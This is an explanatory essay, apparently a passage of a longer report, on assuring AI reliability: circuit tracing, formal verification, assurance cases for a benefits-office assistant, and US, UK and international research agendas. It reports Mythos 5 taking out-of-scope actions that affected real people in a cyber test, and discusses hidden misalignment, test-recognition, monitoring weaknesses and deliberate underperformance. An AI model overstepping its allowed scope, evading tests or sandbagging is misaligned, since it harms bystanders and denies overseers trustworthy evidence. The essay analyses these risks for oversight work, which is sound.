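An attribution graph has too many features to read one by one, so analysts group related ones, which is slow by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do the grouping. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the model recovered a group for the middle step, such as Texas, in 97 (95% interval about 92% to 99%). Its groups also scored as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability. The researchers then used it to label 1,000 graphs from completions of Wikipedia text, and used another model to select the ones worth examining by hand.

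This is a strong result for questions where the researchers already knew what the middle step should be. It shows that the group was present, but researchers would still need to intervene on it to show that the answer depended on it.

Results on less tidy prompts are much weaker. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Automatic labelling reduces the work of reading many graphs, but it can't recover what the replacement model left out.

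A public office could still benefit from tracing. Suppose a model sorts letters into "urgent" and "routine", and it marks a letter about an eviction as routine. A trace might show a strong path from a feature for polite wording to that label. If removing the feature changes the label to "urgent", politeness caused the mistake in this letter. The office could then rewrite a few hundred letters to be more or less polite and count how often the label changes, which requires no access to the model's internals.

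Interpretability is most useful here for suggesting tests that nobody had thought of. It provides much weaker evidence that a fault is absent. If analysts can follow only a quarter of the cases, their failure to find a politeness feature in the others is little evidence that it is absent there. An office that rents a hosted model can't trace the model itself, so it would have to ask the supplier for the tracing results and details of the interventions.

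### Proving something about every input

Formal verification covers a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network scores claims for fast payment from two numbers, x and y. The office wants to prove that the score is positive whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. The network has two units, each of which outputs zero when its sum is negative:

u = max(0, x − y)

v = max(0, x + y − 0.6)

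score = 2u − v

The quickest approach is to track the range of each unit. The smallest possible u is 0.1 and the largest possible v is 0.3, so the score is at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.3, or −0.1. This doesn't prove that the score is positive, but the bound is too low because it combines values that can't occur together: u is smallest when x is 0.4, and v is largest when x is 0.6.

Splitting the problem into cases gives a better answer. If v is zero, the score is 2u, which is at least 0.2. If v is above zero, the score is 2(x − y) − (x + y − 0.6) = x − 3y + 0.6, which is at least 0.1. The score is therefore positive for every input in the range.

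Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid checking most of these cases by using bounds to discard those that can't occur. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a program called Reluplex on networks of this size from an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. They checked, for example, that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching.

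Later programs can handle image classifiers with far more units, sometimes with millions of parameters, but they usually prove something narrower. They typically prove that the label of one photograph stays the same however its pixels change, within a small limit, and each new photograph needs its own proof. Large language models have billions of parameters, which is one reason NIST considers them generally impossible to verify formally.

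Besides size, another obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. Sifakis distinguishes invariant goals, which a system must always respect, from transient goals, which it completes and sets aside. Avoiding collisions and keeping a bank balance positive are invariant goals, while parking a car is a transient one. Engineers can state all of these precisely, as long as the system measures the positions and balances correctly.

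"Behaves helpfully" has no such definition. Somebody would have to specify which replies count as helpful in every possible conversation. That depends on what the claimant meant, what they already knew and what happens when they follow the advice, and none of this is in the network. Experienced caseworkers may disagree about the same reply. A substitute such as "the reply contains a payment rate" is easy to write down, but a reply with the wrong rate would satisfy it. The office could define a helpful reply as one that a second model marks as helpful. The statement would then be exact, but the proof would also count replies that the second model had marked as helpful by mistake.

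Sifakis sees the same gap in official guidelines, many of which require AI to have human-like qualities without providing methods for checking them. He also thinks trustworthy behaviour involves understanding the norms behind it, which would make a full specification even harder. A benefits office could reasonably set aside the question of whether its assistant understands why an answer is right, since a claimant needs the right answer either way.

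### For and against mathematical guarantees

The main argument for a proof is that it doesn't depend on which inputs the testers chose. It covers failures too rare for any practical test to find, as well as inputs an attacker would search for. Supporters of "Guaranteed Safe AI" want to extend proofs to very capable systems. Their proposals combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that the system's actions will meet the specification within that model. The specification would not have to capture everything people want, because ruling out a few catastrophic outcomes would be valuable.

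Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative. The guarantee applies to the modelled world, so it fails if the model omits something important, such as a claimant who misreads a correct reply. Even if proofs become easy to produce, people will still have to choose the specification and check the model of the world against reality. A proof about a network's parameters also no longer applies once the developer retrains the network.

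These objections are strong for a general-purpose assistant and much weaker for a small component with a narrow job. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend what they call the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and get their guarantee from simpler components around it that check its behaviour while it runs. Engineers took a similar approach years ago when they had to use bought-in software of uncertain origin in cars. In the alternative, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance for the AI itself through careful training, internal safeguards and automated examination. Most real systems will fall between the two, depending on how much the engineers rely on the AI to behave well.

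The benefits office could apply this to payment rates. The assistant would never write an amount. It would leave a marked gap naming the benefit, and a short conventional program would fill the gap from the rates table. If the table were unavailable, the program would insert a fixed message saying so. An engineer could prove that every amount the program inserts comes from the table, whatever the assistant does.

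The assistant could still name the wrong benefit, so the proof removes only part of the risk. Guards are also harder to build for systems that have to perceive their surroundings. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to detect those vehicles, which requires machine learning. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby look at ways to place less trust in any one component, such as combining different kinds of detector.

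### An assurance case for one use

Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as justifying a claim that a system will not cause certain harms, or will do so only very rarely. They expect a number for "rarely", such as no more than once in a million demands. They don't count general improvements in reliability as assurance, because a system can be much more reliable than its predecessor even if nobody can say how often it will fail.

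An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. Safety engineers also list defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate the argument if justified.

Suppose the office wants to use its assistant only to tell people the standard weekly rate of a benefit. It claims that over the next six months, no more than 1 in 1,000 replies to website users who ask for a standard rate will give the wrong one. A reply can be wrong because the rates table is wrong, because the reply gives an amount that did not come from the table, or because the assistant names the wrong benefit. The argument for the claim has to address all three causes.

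| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The rates table is correct | Two members of staff check every entry against the published rates | The rates change before anyone updates the table |
| Every amount in a reply comes from the table | A proof about the program, and tests with the database switched off | The assistant writes an amount outside the gap, perhaps in words |
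| The assistant names the right benefit at least 999 times in 1,000 | 3,400 recent questions from website users, with no errors found | The markers miss errors, or the supplier changes the model |

The office then investigates each defeater. If caseworkers overlook one error in ten, the upper bound on the rate of naming errors is 3 / (0.9 × 3,400), or about 1 in 1,020, which is just low enough. If the office had stopped at 2,995 questions, which would have been enough with perfect marking, the claim would have failed.

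The doubt about amounts written in words is more serious, because the proof covers only what the program inserts. The office could have the program block any reply that contains a number outside the gap, whether in digits or in words. The office would then need to test that rule with awkward phrasings, since ordinary code may not recognise every way of writing an amount.

If the office can't resolve a doubt, it should narrow the claim. The test questions came from people who use the website, so the claim doesn't cover people who usually telephone. Those people may describe their benefits differently, and the office would need a sample of their questions before it extended the claim to them.

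An argument with several steps is also less certain than any one of them. If the office is 95% sure of each of the three steps and needs all of them to hold, its confidence in the claim could be as low as 85%. More steps would lower this further, unless they are separate reasons to believe the same thing.

The service can still do harm even if every step holds. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many serious accidents result from unexpected interactions between parts that all work as specified, often because the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a hazard analysis method to a prescription drug monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. With this service, a claimant might be told the correct standard rate and assume she will get that amount, although her savings reduce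 it. The office should watch a few claimants use the service and ask them what they expect to be paid.

The case doesn't settle whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough. If website users ask for a rate 10,000 times a month, the claim allows about ten wrong replies. Launching would be reasonable if the telephone line gives 50 wrong rates per 10,000 questions and staff can correct mistakes before anyone loses money. It would be harder to defend if the existing web page lists every rate correctly.

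### When a change requires new tests

An assurance case applies to one version of a system in one use. Because each piece of evidence supports a particular step in the case, the office can work out which steps a change affects.

| Change | Evidence the office must renew | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The 3,400 questions, and tests for amounts outside the gap | The check of the table and the proof |
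| Staff rewrite the assistant's instructions | The same tests | The check of the table and the proof |
| Benefit rates rise in April | The check of the table | The proof and the 3,400 questions |
| An engineer edits the program | The proof and the tests with the database off | The check of the table and the 3,400 questions |
| People who usually telephone start using it | A sample of their questions | The check of the table and the proof |

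A model update needs more testing than any other change. Retraining may alter answers that have nothing to do with the reason for the update, so a few spot checks are not enough. Conservative Bayesian inference would let the office use its experience of earlier updates to reduce the number of test questions, but only if it starts with high confidence in the new update, and two or three successful updates give little reason for that confidence.

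The proof still holds after a model update because it doesn't refer to the model, which is a practical reason to keep important checks in ordinary code. The office also has to decide in advance what claimants will get while it retests. If the supplier still offers the old version, the office can keep using it. Otherwise, it can send claimants to the list of rates until it finishes testing.

### The UK framework's stages

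*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a British government framework for departments and other public bodies, is more procedural. It divides the work into seven stages: planning and design, data collection and preparation, model development and training, validation and verification, operational readiness, deployment, and monitoring. It lists 21 quality attributes and shows at which stages a team should consider each one. For reliability, it suggests stress tests, fault injection and endurance tests.

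A team begins by identifying risks and setting targets, such as the largest error it will accept. Setting targets first makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing the results. In the next two stages, the team checks whether the data covers the expected uses and whether the model performs equally well for different groups. In one of the framework's examples, a model misses 5% of the cases it should detect in one group and 9% in another. Senior officials later decide whether to launch or stop, and the team retests whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes.

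How much checking a system needs depends on its risk. A tool that corrects typing errors needs light checks, while a system that diagnoses patients needs exhaustive testing and possibly formal verification or an external audit. The framework does not replace legal requirements, and departments can adapt it to their own services.

For the benefits office, the main advantage of following the stages is that the team collects records as it works. An office that started an assurance case a week before launch might discover that nobody had kept the records it needed. The weakness of the stages is that a team could complete every one without showing that its evidence supports the decision. A test accuracy of 92% may beat a target of 90%, but someone still has to explain why 90% was the right target and what could make the test misleading. In an assurance case, the team has to write that explanation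 down. The two methods work well together if the team drafts its claim during planning and adds evidence and doubts at each later stage.

One of the framework's principles, that nobody can trust or fix an AI decision they can't explain or interpret, is much harder to follow. According to the framework, a full explanation may be impossible in some settings, including clinical ones, but staff there should at least be able to interpret what the model might be doing. Circuit tracing can explain so few prompts that a department taking the principle literally could hardly use a language model. Checking the outputs is more realistic for work such as quoting rates, where somebody can find the right answer independently.

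### A real judgement about Anthropic's models

The benefits office can check a payment rate against a table, but developers of the most capable models have no such reference for judging whether a model might secretly work against the people supervising it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long argument about this kind of misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

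The argument has eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that Anthropic would probably catch many harmful actions in time. The first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports much of the rest because it means a model probably couldn't plan and act against its developers without leaving signs they would notice. If so, the absence of such signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong.

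A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Let q be the chance of serious hidden misalignment before testing, and d the chance that the tests would reveal it. Then:

Chance of misalignment after a clean result = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 20%. If the tests would reveal the problem nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has it to about 2%. If they would reveal it only three times in ten, the chance is still about 15%. More tests of the same kind would not help much if the model could evade all of them in the same way.

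Anthropic lists several doubts of its own that would be defeaters in an assurance case. Models may have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger, and some harmful behaviour may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also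 thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

Jurkovic and colleagues therefore accepted the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. This position is coherent. Limited capability may be reason enough to accept the risk from the models under review, but developers are trying to make models more capable, so this reason will get weaker with each new model. To call the risk from a much more capable model low, Anthropic will need better evidence about the model's aims or about the safeguards.

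Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's check before publication. That is a reason to give their judgement more weight, but they assessed Anthropic's written case and did not independently test the models.

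New evidence can also reopen a case when nobody has changed the model. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally available models were off, so this rate does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The result is still relevant to the claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low, because it adds to the known misalignment.

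METR's other reviews show that the outcome depends on the question and on the access reviewers get. METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a different danger, that AI could automate research and development, and found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

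METR had much more information about the August report's section on automated research, including a private version and extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the capability level meant to prompt closer attention. A company can therefore be right that its models are safe enough for now and still be late to notice that they need more scrutiny.

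Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside reviewers can properly audit such reports yet. Companies seldom make structured claims that reviewers could clearly verify or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks don't resolve this, because training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. The benefits office can put a number on wrong payment rates and check it against 3,400 questions. A developer that rates the risk of misalignment as "low" has no comparable test, so its decision to deploy still depends heavily on judgement.

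## How governments decide which research is needed

There is no agreed way to measure how far a question lies from a model's training data, how hard an attacker tried, or how often agents fail in ordinary use. A benefits office can't solve these problems itself, and a company that solves one may keep the method private. Governments therefore try to steer researchers towards some of these gaps. They do this through a series of documents written before any money is allocated, and officials can fund research on testing more easily if one of those documents mentions it.

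### How an agenda is made

In the United States, the process often begins when a commission or panel hears from specialists and writes a report listing what nobody yet knows how to do. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, may then ask the public for comments. Next, officials from several agencies write a joint plan, usually through the National Science and Technology Council, which produced the *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024). The council is the executive branch's main means of coordinating science policy and prepares its research strategies.

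Once a year, the heads of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) send every agency a memo listing research priorities for the budget request it is about to draft. The agencies submit these requests to OMB, the president sends a budget to Congress, and Congress decides what to fund. The July 2026 memo covers fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, so a problem that experts identify today may not get new money for more than a year, even if everyone agrees that it is urgent.

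No document in the chain binds the people who write the next one. Officials can drop a priority without explaining why.

### From a new kind of testing to the AI Action Plan

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the clearest early request for research into how to test AI. It found that the methods for testing older military systems could not give enough assurance about AI, and that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed" (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). It asked the government to spend more on this research, and asked NIST to provide metrics and tools and update them regularly. It also wanted the Defense Department to test continuously and to build real and simulated test ranges for systems that use AI. The commission was thinking mainly of systems that recognise and classify things. Testers can count those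 systems' failures as false positives and false negatives, but a chatbot's free-text answers are harder to score.

In May 2023, the Biden administration updated the government's main plan for AI research, the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. One of its nine strategies was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure, and another was to measure and evaluate them through standards and benchmarks. In December 2024, a bipartisan task force in the House of Representatives made 89 recommendations on AI policy. It supported continued federal funding of basic research and a role for the government in technical standards.

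In April 2025, the Trump administration's OSTP asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan and what part the federal government in particular should play in AI research over the next three to five years. In July 2025, before the new version was ready, the administration published a broader plan, America's AI Action Plan. OSTP led the work and, according to the House Science Committee (2026), drew on more than 10,000 public comments.

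The Action Plan covers interpretability and evaluation in separate passages, both reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy. The interpretability passage acknowledges that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, so the system is hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan therefore proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

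The evaluation passage is more practical. It calls for NIST guidelines that help agencies test AI for their own purposes, research on the science of measuring AI, places to test systems in realistic settings, and meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to share what they have learned. It also suggests that regulators could eventually use evaluations when applying existing law to AI. NIST counts more than 25 actions in the whole plan that name it directly.

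A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked public evidence for 103 recommendations. The administration had produced a finished public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the remaining 33 could not be verified from public information. Evaluation was one of the stronger areas, because CAISI had published tests of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the audit found no public record of how agencies use the results. The number of published evaluations is also weak evidence of progress on the science of measurement, because agencies can test more models without finding better ways to test them.

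### Which texts mention non-determinism

The five documents below do not use the word "non-deterministic" in their main passages on AI research. The table gives the closest wording in each.

| Document | Closest wording | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | "unpredictable in ways that can have significant negative consequences" | Why leaders would refuse to adopt AI |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "hard to predict the behavior of any specific AI system" | Lack of explanation |
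| Memo for fiscal 2027, September 2025 | "reliability, accuracy, robustness" | Examples of what to measure |
| DARPA agenda, June 2026 | "rare but catastrophic failures" | Estimating risk before deployment |
| Memo for fiscal 2028, July 2026 | "reliable operation in real-world environments" | Robots |

The Action Plan's wording could affect which projects get funded. It treats unpredictability as a result of not understanding a model's inner workings, but lack of explanation and run-to-run variation are separate problems. An agency that took the passage literally would fund research on those inner workings. It would have less reason to fund research on how many times to run a test, although that is cheaper and more useful to a benefits office.

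NIST addresses run-to-run variation in its draft guidance on benchmarks, but as advice for testers, not as a statement of what the government wants researchers to study.

### Two budget memos, ten months apart

OMB director Russell Vought and OSTP director Michael Kratsios sent both recent memos. *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities*, a report by Axios (2025), dates the memo for fiscal 2027 to late September 2025. The White House listed AI first in that memo among the technologies in which it wanted American leadership. The areas of emphasis in the paragraph on AI research included making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, and making them secure, resilient and resistant to attack. Better methods for AI evaluation and measurement came near the end of the paragraph, among "additional priorities".

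On 21 July 2026, the 14-page memo *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) set the US government's research priorities for fiscal 2028. It has no item on the validity, reliability or resilience of non-deterministic AI systems.

| Subject | Memo for fiscal 2027 | Memo for fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and measurement of AI | An additional priority, with reliability, accuracy and robustness as examples | No item |
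| Interpretability | An area of emphasis | No item |
| Resilience of AI systems | An area of emphasis, alongside security | No item |
| New AI designs and methods | An area of emphasis | Only models and tools for science |
| AI for scientific discovery | One of several applied priorities | A central priority for all agencies |
| Nearest remaining subjects | | Uncertainty quantification, as a branch of mathematics, and reliable robots |

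The new memo centres on the Genesis Mission, a programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within ten years. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to support AI models for particular sciences, collect data to train them, and build laboratories in which AI systems propose experiments, run them and interpret the results. They say the mission avoids "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

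The missing items are weak evidence that the administration gives testing less priority. It did not single out testing, since research on new AI architectures also disappeared from the list. The memo is also organised differently, and much of it is about how agencies should fund science, with advice on prizes, quick small grants and longer awards. Agencies can still propose testing research, and some of the memo's general principles would support it. For example, developing a better method for estimating rare failures fits well with Kratsios and Vought's view that the government's advantage over industry lies in work whose benefits are slow to arrive, widely shared and hard for any one company to profit from.

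Still, an official proposing such a project for fiscal 2027 could cite a line in that year's memo. The fiscal 2028 memo has no such line, so the same official has to argue from general principles and compete with colleagues whose projects the memo lists. The omission is also a problem for the Genesis Mission. If an AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results, somebody has to know how often its conclusions are wrong, and the memo contains no request for agencies to measure this.

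Some of the missing subjects still appear in defence policy. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, a month after the memo, and meant to be consistent with it, updates the list of technologies critical to national security. Its AI subfields include "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". The previous list, from February 2024, also included "AI assurance and assessment techniques" (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The new list has no equivalent, though it does include testing as a subfield of hypersonic missiles. The strategy describes the subfields as illustrations, not a complete list, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. However, evaluation is now absent from two lists that used to include it.

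### The strategic plan that has not appeared

The new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan could settle the matter. In its July 2025 Action Plan, the US government promised the new plan and said it should prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. A 2020 law requires an update at least every three years, so one was due by May 2026. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 August 2026 that OSTP had still not delivered it.

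The AI research plan had apparently not come out by early December. OSTP's page of recent releases on the White House website, which runs from May to 29 October 2026, does not list it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on "the era of super intelligence" announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", so the plan could eventually appear under an unfamiliar title. The page lists no such plan under the new term either.

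The latest full plan is still the 2023 one, which the current administration has said it wants to rewrite. Agencies preparing requests for fiscal 2028 therefore have an Action Plan that favours research on evaluation, a newer memo that leaves it out, and no detailed plan to reconcile them. The thousands of people and organisations that commented on AI policy in 2025 also can't tell whether their advice on research made any difference.

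### Whether companies would do the research anyway

Kratsios and Vought have a reasonable starting point, because if companies are already doing this research, public money might merely replace theirs. Industry's share of US spending on basic research has doubled over the past half century. AI companies have more computing power than any university, as well as the models and the records of how people use them. OpenAI could test its method of predicting failures because it already had users' conversations. Anthropic developed circuit tracing, and Thinking Machines Lab showed how to make a model's output repeatable.

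Companies also have a commercial reason to improve reliability, since customers stop paying for an assistant that keeps making mistakes. Public research can be slow, as the medical trial of chatbots showed.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the government's own case against relying on industry. It is the agenda for the programme that the Action Plan proposed, and DARPA wrote it with guidance from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI. It argues that military and intelligence agencies need AI that works where lives are at stake, connects safely to old equipment and meets strict certification rules. Private companies don't focus on these problems because they offer no quick commercial return, so the problems remain "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA has an interest in making this argument because it justifies DARPA's own programme. But representatives of eight leading AI companies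 attended the January 2026 workshop that agreed on the research problems, so the companies at least accepted that the problems were worth listing.

The same reasoning applies outside defence. A benefits office needs to know how an AI assistant treats claimants who describe their problems badly, but no AI company will earn much by finding out. A good method for measuring recovery after an outage would help every company's customers equally, so the company that paid for it would gain no advantage over its rivals.

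Conflicts of interest are another problem. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may have reason to understate what their models can do if strong capabilities would bring stricter rules. They may therefore invest too little in ways to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. Developers also decide which of their own results to publish, and outside reviewers such as METR depend on the access developers give them.

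The answer probably differs by subject. Companies will keep working on repeatable output, because customers want it and engineers need it to find faults. They have less reason to develop shared failure statistics, independent checks on their own claims, or tests for public services with small budgets. The Genesis memo's rule about private capital is sensible if officials apply it to each research problem separately, but if they applied it to AI as a whole, they would leave out problems that attract very little private capital.

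In DARPA's programme, university teams do the research and companies provide models and computing power. The agency hopes that the companies will invest once the work looks less risky. DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months, which is much faster than the usual chain of plans and memos. The current version has 15 problems, five each on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. One is to build evaluations that credibly predict how an agent will perform in use, which DARPA thinks today's fixed benchmarks cannot do. Another is to trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals, which people who rent a hosted model don't have. A third is to find ways to check the results of AI systems that do science when those systems surpass the checkers' expertise, and to test any automated judges used for this.

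### Ten gaps between machine learning and safety engineering

Agendas by outside experts tend to be more specific. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) looks at physical systems with learned parts, such as self-driving cars and medical imaging. It identifies ten research gaps:

| Subject | What researchers need to develop |
|---|---|
| Data | Tools for specifying what training data a component needs, and for collecting it |
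| Benchmarks | Public datasets for safety-critical tasks, with the harm in each scenario |
| Learning methods | Algorithms and theory that still work when conditions change |
| Shortcuts | Practical ways to prevent or detect reliance on misleading patterns |
| Explanation | Methods that show the basis for a prediction without a lot of manual work |
| Expressing uncertainty | A general way to state it for complex predictions, such as the shape of a tumour |
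| Calibrating uncertainty | A general way to make those statements match what happens in use |
| Verification | Proof methods that work on larger networks, and alternatives to them |
| Evaluation in use | Tests of the whole system's reliability, robustness and resilience throughout its life |
| Metrics | Measures and safeguards for particular tasks and conditions |

The proposal for benchmarks differs most from current practice. Most benchmarks give one average over a fixed set of examples. The National Academies want each dataset divided into scenarios, so that developers can reduce the risk below an agreed limit however common each scenario is. Suppose a car's vision system makes a dangerous mistake on 1 in 100,000 dry trips and 1 in 1,000 snowy ones. It would make about 2 such mistakes per 100,000 trips in a city where 1% of trips are snowy, and about 21 in a city where 20% are. An average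 from the first city would understate the risk in the second by a factor of about ten. With separate results for dry and snowy trips, either city could calculate its own risk.

The National Academies also distinguish evaluating a learned component from evaluating the complete system where people use it. They find far more research on the component, most of it on reliability under expected conditions. Researchers have recently begun to study robustness to small changes. Resilience, which the National Academies define as performing or recovering under unexpected conditions, is "largely unaddressed".

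This agenda suits cars and medical scanners better than chatbots. The National Academies conclude that existing proof methods can't scale enough to give meaningful guarantees for large language models, and that these models are not yet ready for safety-critical use. The Academies also don't rank the ten gaps or estimate what it would cost to fill them, so officials with limited funding would need another way to choose among them.

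### What 53 experts ranked highest

O'Brien and colleagues tried to rank areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them between December 2024 and March 2025, but only 53 did. Each chose the broad categories they knew about and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 on two statements. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

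The researchers averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. These are the top-ranked area and some that bear on testing:

| Rank | Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
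| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

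The order at the top is sensitive to individual ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 3, its score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. People also rated only fields they had chosen, so a high score may reflect more generous raters rather than a better opportunity.

The result for evaluation methodology is firmer, because it had more ratings than almost any other area and the raters agreed unusually well. O'Brien and colleagues rank it 12th in their text but 14th in their table. The difference probably arises because they require a top area to average at least 4 on both statements, and two of the areas above it fall short on tractability. Several respondents suggested borrowing methods from experimental psychology, such as checks on validity, as Wallach and colleagues also recommend.

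Respondents rated checking and applying existing interpretability methods as more promising than tracing more features and circuits, and they disagreed strongly about the value of tracing. This fits the limited success of circuit tracing so far.

The survey's definitions also shaped its results. An assistant that misinforms thousands of claimants would rarely cause 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so research to prevent such errors would score poorly on importance. The $10 million limit disadvantages work that needs large teams or many years. The 29 areas left out include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, because very few respondents chose those categories. About half of the respondents who described themselves worked in universities, and only one worked mainly for a government. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence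 among many, which seems right. It is good evidence that specialists want better evaluation methods, but it does not reliably show which of the top 15 areas should be funded first.

### Agendas in Britain and across borders

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute both sets a research agenda and carries it out. Its agenda, published in 2025, concentrates on serious risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, and loss of human control. It also covers safeguards and the science of evaluations, including the statistical work behind HiBayES. The institute has its own researchers, so it can start on a problem without waiting for a budget memo. But its remit is security, so it has less reason to study everyday failures such as a wrong payment rate.

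The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China. It divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It calls for more precise and repeatable measurement in risk assessment, and for research on how developers can specify what they want from a system and verify that they got it. It also seeks to identify research that rivals could share because all of them would benefit, as competing airlines benefit from each other's accident reports. Like the National Academies, the group did not rank its priorities. A document that so many people from competing countries and companies can support is likely to list every important subject and leave others to decide which should come first.

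The international network of government AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The institutes have tested the same models together in several languages to learn how differences in method affect the results. This can make one country's results useful in another. The network doesn't control its members' research budgets, so members can agree on how to run a test, but the network can't ensure that anyone develops the methods it lacks.

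All these agendas include better evaluation, and most also include interpretability and security against attack. Few give much space to running the same task repeatedly and reporting how the results vary, perhaps because this seems like good practice rather than research. But nobody has settled how many runs are needed to evaluate an agent, or how to combine those runs with changes in its tools and users.

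They agree much less about resilience, because they use the word differently. The memo for fiscal 2027 uses it alongside robustness and security, which suggests systems that withstand attackers. DARPA wants groups of agents to degrade gracefully when an enemy has taken over some of them. The Singapore Consensus and the British institute use the term largely for society's ability to cope with AI. Only the National Academies clearly ask researchers to study how a system with learned parts recovers from something unexpected.

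## How the research is funded

A government can call AI testing a priority without funding it. In the United States, Congress passes two kinds of law before a programme is fully established. An authorization permits the programme and often limits its spending, and an appropriation provides the money. A priority can fail at either stage, or at several points before and after them.

### From a request to a grant

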